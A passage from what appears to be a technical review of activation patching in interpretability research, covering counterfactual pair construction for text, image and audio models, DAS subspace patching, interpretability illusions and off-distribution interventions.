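The correctness direction comes from a probe that predicts whether an option is the right one. It gives better results under letter matching, but it could do so without containing any information about letters. White is correct in both prompts, so matching by content replaces one "correct" value with another and should change very little. Matching by letter marks "(A) grey" as correct, and the model answers A. This explanation is simpler than the researchers' interpretation that the direction is tied to the letter.

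The whole-state patches are better evidence about letters. When only the letters are swapped and the researcher matches by content, the text and position are the same in both runs, so the effect of 1.02 in Llama must come from letter information. This information is already present at the line breaks, well before the model has to answer. When the texts are swapped, Llama recovers more with content matching and Qwen with letter matching, so the study does not support a single account of how models store an option.

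### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

A researcher can relabel the options of a question freely, but replacing Paris with Tokyo changes the country, the continent and the language at once. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates such attributes by applying the same patch to several prompts about the same city.

Suppose part of a state is supposed to hold the continent. The researcher runs "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces that part with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The researcher then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain French. The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Isolate score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same:

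$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Isolate}}{2}$$

A patch that does nothing scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Isolate, while a patch that turns everything about Paris into Tokyo scores 1 on Cause and 0 on Isolate. Both get 0.5 overall, so the two separate scores are more informative than their average. Mueller and colleagues' version of the test also gives equal weight to prompts that should change and prompts that should not. On that version, whole-state patching averaged between 45% and 53%, about as good as no patch. DAS reached 64–85% at the best layers, depending on the model and attribute.

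RAVEL covers 3,552 cities as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The source prompt can be a question about an attribute or a Wikipedia sentence that only mentions the entity. The Wikipedia sentences are the stricter test, because a patch from a question could copy the answer instead of the attribute. At the end of "Tokyo is in the continent of", for example, the model has already computed the answer "Asia", which a patch at the last token could copy. Mueller and colleagues generally got lower scores for the country attribute in Gemma 2 with Wikipedia sources.

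Some attributes may not be separable even in principle. If a patch moves Paris to Japan, the Isolate score requires the model to still place Paris in Europe. A model that works out the continent from the country would fail, although the patch changed the right information. Huang and colleagues accept that some pairs of attributes cannot be fully separated, and treat this as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge. *SAEBench* (2025), which applies the test to sparse autoencoders, gives an example with less closely connected attributes, in which the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French.

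### Generating pairs and checking them

Writing several versions of every prompt by hand is slow. CircuitKIT, a library presented in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), automates much of this work. The user writes templates for the clean and corrupted prompts, and the library fills them from the columns of a dataset. It can also generate the corrupted prompt by editing the clean one.

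Seth and colleagues distinguish edits by their intended effect on the answer. Answer-changing edits replace a name, substitute a word of the same grammatical type, or reverse who does what to whom, and they produce the corrupted inputs used to find a circuit. Answer-preserving edits reword the prompt or add an irrelevant sentence, and they are used to test whether a circuit still works after a superficial change. Rewording a prompt leaves no difference in the answer for a circuit search to trace, so CircuitKIT warns when a search pairs a prompt with its rewording.

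An automatic edit may not have the effect its label describes. For example, replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in a question about the country leaves the answer as France. In multiple-choice questions, where the output is a letter, an edit can also change the correct answer without changing the correct letter. Changing pink to yellow in the salmon question changes the correct colour, but the correct letter is still D.

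Before a search, CircuitKIT grades a dataset green, yellow or red, based partly on whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether the clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens. Correct answers on both prompts show that the model can do the task, but not how it does it. In the colour questions, it could pick the option that repeats a word from the question, so *When Models Decide and When They Bind* also used ARC. Some pairs also pass by luck, since random guessing among four letters gets both answers right one time in 16.

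By default, CircuitKIT drops pairs of prompts that differ in length. But prompts of equal length can still have misaligned tokens. If "light blue" takes two tokens and "red" takes one, swapping these two options keeps the total length the same but moves the line break between them. A patch at that line break would then copy the state of a different kind of token. Checking that every patched site has the same position in both prompts avoids this.

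CircuitKIT also marks a faithfulness score as invalid when the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is close to zero or has the wrong sign. This is sensible for a score that divides by the gap, but it would reject the versions of the box question that change only the content or only the position, because their correct answer is still B. A researcher can keep these versions by counting how often the patched model gives the predicted letter. A large gap also doesn't guarantee that a version is useful. The version in the usual order has a large gap, but it doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of letter.

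Another check is to patch in a state from an unrelated prompt. If that does as much harm as the intended patch, the effect may come from disrupting the model rather than from the information under study. The unrelated prompt must be chosen carefully because it has its own answer. For a claim about letters or positions in the box question, a suitable source is a different question whose answer is also second and labelled B. Patching a site that holds only the letter or the position should leave the answer unchanged. This control cannot show whether the site is specific to multiple-choice questions or plays the same role in every task.

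Li and Subramani controlled for the choice of site by comparing each task's circuit with randomly chosen components of the same number and type. Removing the circuit for colour questions did more harm than removing the random set, so the circuit matters. But it may not be specific to colour questions, since removing other tasks' circuits did almost as much harm on average. The components a search selected depended more on the method than on the task. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

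Held-out prompts test whether a result depends on particular words. Huang and colleagues set aside a quarter of the entities for one test and a quarter of the templates for another, so neither test combines a new entity with a new template. Held-out templates can reveal that a direction fits only the wording it was trained on, but they can't reveal a confound that every template shares. For example, if every question letters its options in the usual order, no number of new questions can distinguish a direction that encodes an option's position from one that encodes its letter.

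## Images, speech and free text: inputs without a matching replacement

The multiple-choice questions were easy to corrupt because a researcher could replace one colour word or option letter and leave the other tokens in place. Photographs are harder because replacing a puppy with a goat also changes the outline, the shadow and often the background. In a recording, replacing "open" with "closed" may delay every later word because "closed" may take longer to say. For a paragraph of natural text, there is rarely another that differs in only one respect and has the same number of tokens. Two answers written by a model can differ in length by hundreds of tokens.

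### Pairs of photographs

A vision-language model answers questions about an image by cutting it into patches, turning each patch into a vector and combining these vectors with the text. Earlier patching work on such models had added Gaussian noise to the image. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, used pairs of real images instead. They call these semantic image pairs, and matched them by the labels in three existing datasets:

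| Dataset | What differs within a pair | What the labels keep fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | Subject, verb or object | The other two | A puppy or a goat lying on grass |
| MIT-States | State of an object | The object | A modern or an ancient building |
| Facial Expressions | Emotion | A greyscale photograph of a face | A happy or an angry person |

Each image came with a question offering two answers, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" For each dataset, Golovanevsky and colleagues used 500 questions that the model BLIP had answered correctly, half of them with the correct option first. BLIP got only 16.1% of the SVO-Probes questions right, although guessing between two options should give 50%. The scoring required an exact match, including capital letters and verb endings, so many rejected answers may have named the right option in the wrong form.

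The experiments tested BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. BLIP has separate cross-attention layers in which text tokens attend to the image, while LLaVA puts image and text into one sequence and uses ordinary self-attention. The experiments used denoising, which here meant running the model on the goat image and copying in states from the puppy image. The states were patched at text tokens. Because the question is the same in both runs, these positions match even if the animals are in different parts of the picture.

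The labels don't control for everything that differs between two images. Two faces with different emotions usually belong to different people, and two photographs of animals on grass can differ in lighting, angle and scenery. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that this matters little, because image encoders recognise objects against many backgrounds. The score also compares only the two answer options, so a difference in lighting that favours neither doesn't affect it. But a background associated with one of the answers, such as a hillside behind the goat, could still contribute to a patch's effect.

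To keep the background the same, they also made corrupted images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can repaint part of a picture. For example, it changed a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. The patching results for BLIP looked much the same as with the original pairs, which is good evidence that differences in background had not caused them. Some generated images had other faults, such as extra fingers.

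A corrupted image can also be too close to the original to be informative. In their student project *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu studied GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, using 256 images that they corrupted with adversarial noise, which is almost invisible but makes the classifier choose a wrong label. Each corrupted image lines up with its original pixel by pixel. For each image, one neuron restored far more of the logit difference than the others, about 0.2 of it on average, but the 256 images had 184 different top neurons. The noise is computed separately for each image and target label, so the pairs do not share a single difference in meaning that one component could carry.

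### Heads that matter across tasks

Golovanevsky and colleagues also corrupted the text, by replacing both answer options with unrelated ones of the same token length. They called a head universal if its effect was at least two standard deviations above the average across the tasks. Of BLIP's three universal heads, one (head 3.0) met this threshold for both image and text corruption, one only for image corruption, and one only for text corruption. LLaVA had seven heads that met it for both, although the paper's appendix counts six.

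They then looked at where these heads attend. Head 3.0 in BLIP links a word to the matching part of the image, and for "anger" it attends to the mouth. Head 5.3 attends away from the object. The third BLIP head and all the shared heads in LLaVA reduce attention to a few uninformative image patches that otherwise receive most of it. Patching showed that these heads affect the answer, but their roles are inferred from attention maps, which do not show what information a head passes on.

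The result for LLaVA depended heavily on which token was patched. At the correct answer option, the largest average change in logit difference was 0.016, and no head qualified as universal. At "Assistant:", the last part of the prompt, the change reached 0.4 for some heads. A researcher who patched only the answer option, which worked well in BLIP, would have concluded that LLaVA has no important heads for these tasks.

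In BLIP, image corruption gave larger effects than text corruption, which Golovanevsky and colleagues interpret as a sign that BLIP relies more on the image. But the two corruptions are hard to compare. Replacing the puppy in the image with a goat makes "goat" the correct option, whereas replacing the words "puppy" and "goat" in the question removes both options but leaves a puppy in the image, so the model may still favour "puppy". If so, the clean and corrupted outputs differ more under image corruption, which gives image patches a larger difference to restore, whichever input the model relies on more.

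Other studies find less sharing between tasks. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) compared locating an object with judging a spatial relation in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two tasks shared two of their top ten heads and seven of their top 50, a small overlap but more than the roughly 0.1 and 2.4 expected by chance among the model's 1,024 heads. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that localization and classification use different small sets of heads. Golovanevsky and colleagues' three tasks all require the model to choose between two named options, so some of their universal heads may be specific to that format rather than general to vision.

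### Do image pairs work better than noise?

Patching BLIP's MLPs had effects in the middle layers when the inputs were semantic pairs, but only the last MLP layer stood out when the image was corrupted with Gaussian noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because studies of language models have repeatedly found that middle-layer MLPs matter.

This is a weak standard of comparison. The best-known of those studies, Meng and colleagues' work on factual recall, used Gaussian noise, and Zhang and Nanda found that its middle-layer peak nearly disappeared when they replaced tokens instead. The agreement with the Stable Diffusion pairs is a better argument for semantic pairs, because it shows that the result holds when the corrupted images are made differently. Noise might also give different results at different strengths, as it does in text.

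Some newer designs don't need a matching second photograph. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) averages a head's output at the last token over many prompts about one visual relation, then inserts the average into a prompt whose context is uninformative. Averaging dilutes the details of any single image but keeps whatever the prompts share, including the question format. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) studies a model that gives the coordinates of points in an image. It replaces the attention map for one point with the map for another and measures how far the output moves towards the second point's coordinates. The effect peaked sharply in layer 19. If both points are in the same image, the background is identical.

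### Recordings that contradict a transcript

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that accept both speech and text. When a recording and a transcript disagree, these models tend to follow the transcript. The clean input is a sentence such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font", and the counterfactual input changes "Closed" to "Open". Other pairs change a number, a length of time or a negation. The model then chooses between the two versions, labelled A and B in random order.

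The benchmark they started from had recordings of only one version of each sentence, so they generated speech for both. They adjusted the speaking rate and the silence at the end, and had another language model reword sentences that were still the wrong length. They discarded recordings whose audio token counts did not match. This left 246 to 367 audio pairs for each model and type of change.

These pairs keep the question, the answer options, the total length and most of the sentence fixed, but the timing of each word can still differ. If "closed" lasts longer than "open", the same audio position can fall on different sounds in the two recordings. Speaking rate and padding can also differ within a pair. Matching each word's start time, or comparing whole spans of audio, would handle this misalignment better than matching total length.

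Cho and colleagues used gradient estimates to find one circuit for the text version of the task and another for the audio version. They then replaced everything outside a circuit with its counterfactual values and computed faithfulness:

$$S(c) = \frac{G_{\text{circuit}} - G_{\text{counterfactual}}}{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

Here *G* is the logit difference, and the score is the normalised patching effect applied to a whole circuit. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score for indirect objects does not subtract a counterfactual score, so percentages from the two scores are not directly comparable. Cho and colleagues kept the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8. If *G* is 4 on the clean input and −4 on the counterfactual, the circuit passes with a logit difference above 2.4, which is 60% of the clean value. The circuits contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio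 and 10% in Ultravox.

They then gave the models a recording and a transcript that disagreed, and replaced each circuit's values with averages. The table gives the share of answers that followed the recording:

| Model | Change | Intact model | Text circuit removed | Audio circuit removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Adjective | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Negation | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
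| Qwen2-Audio | Number | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Time | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ultravox | Adjective | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Ultravox | Negation | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Ultravox | Number | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Ultravox | Time | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Removing the text circuit made both models follow the recording most of the time, so the audio information must still be present when they follow the transcript. The table does not establish Cho and colleagues' further conclusion that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. Suppose the transcript adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of its answer and the recording adds 2 in favour of the other. The model gives the transcript's answer, and removing the transcript's contribution switches it to the recording's answer, even though neither contribution affects the other. The table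 includes the four conditions needed to measure an interaction, but the calculation would have to use logit differences instead of the share of answers.

A second experiment, which needed no length-matched pairs, copied the audio states from a late layer into an earlier one across the whole audio span. The share of answers that followed the recording rose from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox. With natural voices, the average gains were smaller, at 0.13 and 0.02 respectively.

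### Finding circuits without a corrupted prompt

Free text has the same length problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) keeps the token length fixed in all its corrupted prompts so that EAP-IG can match them to the clean prompts position by position. Keeping the length fixed is manageable for templates but much harder for ordinary prose.

*Beyond Patching* avoids the problem by using paraphrases, which are easier to write than matched counterfactuals. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, takes 100 examples of a task with five paraphrases each. For every paraphrase, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights instead of its internal states. The weights are the same whatever the length of the prompt, so the paraphrases need not line up. The method then proceeds as follows:

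1. Average the gradients over the five paraphrases of each example, which reduces the influence of wording.
2. For the attention heads of one layer, or its MLP, find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size across the examples.
3. Score each head or MLP weight matrix *u* by multiplying two numbers:

$$I(u) = \text{consistency} \times \text{share}(u)$$

Consistency is high if the gradients of that layer's heads, or of its MLP, point in similar directions across examples. The share measures how much of the main directions falls on the weights of *u*, adjusted for how many weights *u* has.

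In GPT-2 small, the resulting head rankings were about as good as those from attribution patching on six tasks. On four of them, including gender bias and one version of subject-verb agreement, the top ten heads were better. On the indirect-object task, all of the top ten belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads, as did EAP-IG's top ten. Ranking heads by gradient size alone did worse, so the gain comes from the shared directions. The only other model tested was Pythia-160M, about the same size as GPT-2 small.

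The method still needs a contrast for some tasks, because the loss is a logit difference and the researcher has to choose a wrong answer. Computing the gradient also replaces nothing in the model, so it is not an intervention. The evidence that the heads matter comes from patching them afterwards with clean and corrupted prompts. *Beyond Patching* calls this test noising in one place and denoising in another, which makes the curves harder to interpret.

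The test may also undervalue the method, because patching cannot detect a component that has the same value on both prompts. If the paraphrases reveal such a component and the task needs it, it still counts as a mistake in the ranking. For a behaviour with no usable pair, the ranking would need a different check, such as mean ablation. *Beyond Patching* presents the method as a complement to patching and suggests using it to choose where to patch.

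*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) also finds candidates without patching. It traces the directions of the answer tokens back through the model, then patches the resulting circuit. On the indirect object task, it groups duplicate token heads with the negative name movers, although duplicate token heads normally help GPT-2 small find the right name. As with name mover 9.6, a head's direct contribution can have the opposite sign from its overall effect, and only an intervention shows the overall effect.

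Paraphrases can help even when a search uses corrupted prompts. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single user prompt. EAP-IG sometimes failed on the original wording, but a circuit found on a paraphrase worked on the original. The method therefore generates several candidate circuits and keeps the best. Because selecting by score on one prompt favours circuits that score well by chance, the selected circuit's score probably overstates how well it would do on another wording.

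### Reasoning traces of different lengths

Letting a model reason in writing can change which components it depends on. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) patched between two visual puzzles that differ in which position holds the relational match. Removing the three strongest heads from Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance, but accuracy returned to 100% when the model wrote out its reasoning first. A circuit found on one-word answers may therefore explain little about how the model produces longer ones.

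In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) compared a clean run, in which the model writes out its reasoning, with a corrupted run, in which it answers at once. Most tokens in the clean run have no counterpart in the corrupted one, but both runs contain the phrase "The answer is", so the position after it is comparable. They copied a head's output at each reasoning token in turn into that position, then averaged the effects by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers.

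Patching single heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B had little effect, so Dura and colleagues patched the top three heads from each part of speech together. This moved the output towards the clean run. Patching in reasoning from a different problem had a weaker effect, and patching in random values did not help. With reasoning, the model originally gave 21 correct answers out of 32. Setting the selected heads to zero reduced this to none, while removing randomly chosen heads reduced it to 12.

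The design solves the alignment problem, but the patched state may be off-distribution, because the model never normally produces the head output for a word like "friends" just before an answer. Random values are a weak control for this, since they are even less like real states. Reasoning from another problem is a better control. The two prompts also contain different worked examples, so the runs differ in more than the presence of reasoning. Finally, a late reasoning token may already hold the final number, so a patch from the same problem could simply copy the answer.

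*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) chooses token positions by their role instead of their place in the sequence. One group contains the tokens of the question, and another contains filler tokens, such as line breaks and indentation in Gemma's responses or punctuation in DeepSeek's. Researchers can then identify comparable positions in responses with different wording. But if one response has more line breaks than the other, they still have to decide which ones to pair.

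A model's written reasoning can be replaced with text of any length, because the model processes the replacement as ordinary text and nothing inside the model has to be aligned. *RFEval* (2026) generates flawed reasoning for a question and tests whether the model's answer follows it. For logic problems, the flawed reasoning must use only the people and properties in the question, sound confident, and leave out the conclusion so that the model cannot just copy an answer. This test can show whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, but finding the components responsible for that dependence still requires an intervention inside the model.

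## Sentiment and gender directions: patching part of a state

A single state in a language model can hold many things, such as the topic of a film review, its grammar and whether the reviewer liked the film. Whole-state patching copies all of them. To test a claim about only one, researchers can copy part of the state, as Mueller and colleagues did for the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. The part is usually a single direction or a small subspace, and researchers often train it to have the effect they are looking for. Patching a trained part can change the output more than patching the whole state, so it matters how much of its effect comes from the training rather than the model.

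### One direction in two dimensions

A state with two numbers is a point on a plane, and a direction *d* is an arrow of length 1 on that plane. Patching along *d* makes the state in the base run, which receives the patch, match the source state along *d* and leaves everything perpendicular to *d* unchanged:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(d \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, d$$

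Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give an example that works out as follows if the base state is (0, 0), the source state is (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two coordinates:

| What the patch copies | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction in which the two states differ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A direction at 22.5° to that one | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
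| The direction perpendicular to the slanted one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Both inputs have a second coordinate of 0, so patching the whole state doesn't change it. Patching along the slanted direction turns part of the change in the first coordinate into a change in the second, which also raises the output. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves the second coordinate the opposite way, so its effect is negative. The two effects add up to 1, the effect of patching the whole state.

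If the output depended only on the second coordinate, patching the whole state would not change the output. Patching along a direction at 45° would still move the state to (0.5, 0.5) and raise the output by 0.5.

### How DAS trains a direction

Real states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers need a way to choose the direction. One simple choice is the difference between the average states for two kinds of input, such as positive and negative reviews. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction on the effect of the patch itself. For sentiment, the procedure is:

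1. Take a positive review as the base and a negative one as the source. If the direction holds the sentiment, patching it should change the model's verdict from "great" to "terrible".
2. Patch along the current direction, which starts out random, and compute the cross-entropy loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability of "terrible".
3. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to lower the loss, keeping the model's weights fixed.
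4. After training, count how often the patch produces the predicted answer on new pairs. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

For larger subspaces, DAS trains a matrix that re-expresses the state in new coordinates. The researcher copies the coordinates assigned to one variable, then transforms the state back. In the original method, the researcher had to find the right number of coordinates by trial and error. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number during training by giving each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to copy.

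A subspace can have high accuracy without storing the variable as a single unit. In the original study, researchers found a subspace that perfectly matched whether one word entails another, but they could split it into parts that represented the identities of the words. They could not do the same with a subspace for whether two objects are equal.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a patch can make a model behave as if a feature had changed by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their toy network stores its input *x* as the state (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate is disconnected, because it changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always 0. The network therefore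 computes its answer from the third coordinate alone. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, gives this result:

| Run | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base, *x* = 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Source, *x* = 3 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Base, patched along (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The patched network gives exactly the source output, although the third coordinate still has its base value. The change in the disconnected coordinate caused the patch to move the dormant one.

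Makelov and colleagues also trained directions on the indirect-object task. Patching one direction in an MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%. They consider this direction an illusion. Patching a direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual state. They consider this second direction largely faithful to the model's computation. So they do not reject subspace patching, but they want more evidence than a change in the output.

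Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so a search for illusions could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. If someone established such a pathway in a real model, they would treat it as evidence of latent causal structure.

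Part of the disagreement is about which claim the patch should support. The toy direction controls the output, so patching it shows what could change the network's answer, but not how the network normally computes that answer, because the second coordinate is 0 on every input.

### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose whole-state patching as a reference for any trained direction because it involves no training. Its effect is known in advance at some sites. Copying one layer's states at every position between inputs whose tokens line up reproduces the source output, and so does copying the last layer's state at the last position. Either patch therefore has the same effect as changing the input, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call the total effect.

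Patching a trained direction can still score higher than patching the whole state. Tigges and colleagues (2024) trained a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B that scored 109.8% when they patched it at every position of a layer. Patching the whole state there gives exactly 100%. They had trained the direction by patching only at the adjective, not at every position, as for the published score.

By itself, that 109.8% is weak evidence of an excess over 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment with three random starts, they got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The interval included 100% in six of the seven models they tested and lay below 100% in the other. The highest score was 198.8%, in Pythia-410M. Its interval included 100% only because of a small-sample correction, which they chose after seeing the first result for that model.

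The evidence is much stronger for the final state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single DAS directions in that state on up to 90 tasks in each of fourteen models. In 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations they analysed, the direction's effect was reliably larger than the total effect. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

The explanation is the same as in the two-dimensional example. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let *w* be the gradient of the output score with respect to the state. For small changes:

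$$\text{effect of } d \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta), \qquad \text{effect of the whole state} \approx w \cdot \Delta$$

If perpendicular directions together cover the whole space, the effects of patching each one add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

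The maximum depends on the angle θ between *w* and Δ. When all pairs share the same *w*, or their states all differ along one line, the best single direction lies halfway between *w* and the average Δ:

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The formula gives 1.207 at 45°, as in the example. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the final state was 79.7°, and the formula gives about 3.3 at that angle. Most of the difference between the two states was perpendicular to the direction that determines the answer, and patching along a slanted direction can turn some of that difference into an effect on the output.

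Using closer input pairs does not solve the problem. The agreement tasks in CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate linguistic information, change the noun as well as its number, as in "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that changed only the number. The median effect of DAS was 1.20–2.14 times the total effect on these pairs, depending on the model, and 1.17–2.09 times on the original pairs. The effect of DAS usually still exceeded the total effect when tested on new names or new prompts.

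### Changing the training objective

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, so DAS can lower the loss by increasing the patch's effect even after the patched model favours that answer as strongly as the source run does.

To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same random directions but replaced the loss with the squared difference between the patch's effect and the total effect. At the final state, the effects of the trained directions differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. This shows that the loss largely determines the size of a trained effect. It does not show that the new directions represent the variable better, because a direction trained to reach a certain value will tend to reach it.

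Most sites inside the network carry only part of the total effect, so the researcher has to measure the effect of patching the whole state at each site. In six small models, patching the direction found by DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Training with squared error to match the total effect still gave an excess at most sites, because that target was too high. Training to match the site's own whole-state effect removed most of the excess. Patching along the difference between average states, which needs no training, also came close to the whole-state effect on the tasks that allowed the comparison.

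Much of the excess inside the network involves attention. In one example, a review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", patching the trained direction at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 86% of the total effect, while patching the whole state produced about 10%. The direction could make a later attention head attend more strongly to that word. With all later attention weights fixed at their base values, the direction's effect fell to 9%. Across all sites, fixing these weights removed 58% of the summed excess but left 90% of the summed whole-state effect.

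This also changes how to interpret rankings of methods. In CausalGym's results, the median DAS score is 2.1 to 3.1 times the whole-state score, depending on model size. But CausalGym also reports a stricter score, which subtracts a method's performance on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that score, DAS did no better than patching the whole state on the median task in seven of nine model sizes.

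Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that CausalGym's code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, which matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected the swap in five models, the median score for the difference between averages rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%. The DAS score remained well above 100%.

### A check against the whole state

For any trained direction, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps:

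1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Also measure what the site adds when another part of the sentence is already patched in the same layer, since some sites matter only in combination. Use the larger effect.
2. Divide the trained direction's effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
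3. If the whole state has no reliable positive effect but the direction does, do not conclude that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with later attention weights fixed. For the film review, the check gives these results, as percentages of the total effect:

| Site | Whole state | DAS direction | DAS direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 50% | 31% | 30% |
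| "cherished", layer 10 | 10% | 86% | 9% |
| Second "I", layer 16 | About 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Final state | 100% | 298% | 298% |

The DAS results put "cherished" well above "sweet", but the whole-state results give the opposite order. The effect at "I" is weak evidence about the model's normal computation. The excess at the final state does not depend on attention, because no attention layer comes after it.

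The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can pass a misleading direction. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the direction that uses the dormant coordinate has exactly the same effect as the whole state, which gives a ratio of 1. A ratio above 1 can also be legitimate. If a state holds two signals that the model really uses and that push the answer in opposite directions, copying only one will have a larger effect than copying both. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect. This is a good reason not to claim that the site has a large overall effect, but it does not show that the isolated signal is artificial. In the agreement tasks, their pairs differ only in number, so a cancelling signal from the noun itself is unlikely to explain the results.

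Whole-state patching is also the wrong standard for a claim that a direction changes one attribute and leaves others alone, as in RAVEL.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Copying part of a state combines values that may never occur together. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues illustrate this with natural states that fill a disc. If the radius is 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough such patches, some will produce states outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

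Zhang and Nanda had already found signs of off-distribution states when they corrupted inputs with noise. Grant and colleagues measured the distance between patched and natural states for three other methods: patching along the difference between averages, replacing states with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the distance exceeded the baseline for natural states alone.

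Such a difference, or divergence, can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state *h* by a matrix *W*, any change *v* for which *Wv* = 0 has no effect, because *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. Later layers may also use only the sign of a value, in which case a patched value of 5 has the same effect as a natural value of 1, even if the model never naturally produces a 5.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway. The patch may then produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use, or change behaviour in ways that the researcher's prompts do not reveal. A hidden pathway is a problem for a claim about the model's normal computation, but it may be acceptable if the claim is only that a patch can control the answer. A change that has no effect on the final output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

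To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps patched states closer to natural ones. In a Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the term reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. They present this as a first step because it reduces divergence in general without identifying which part is harmful.

### Planting silent pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) built hidden pathways into GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", and gender, with prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", followed by "he" or "she". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

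Each pathway consists of 24 added units in a later layer. A unit computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

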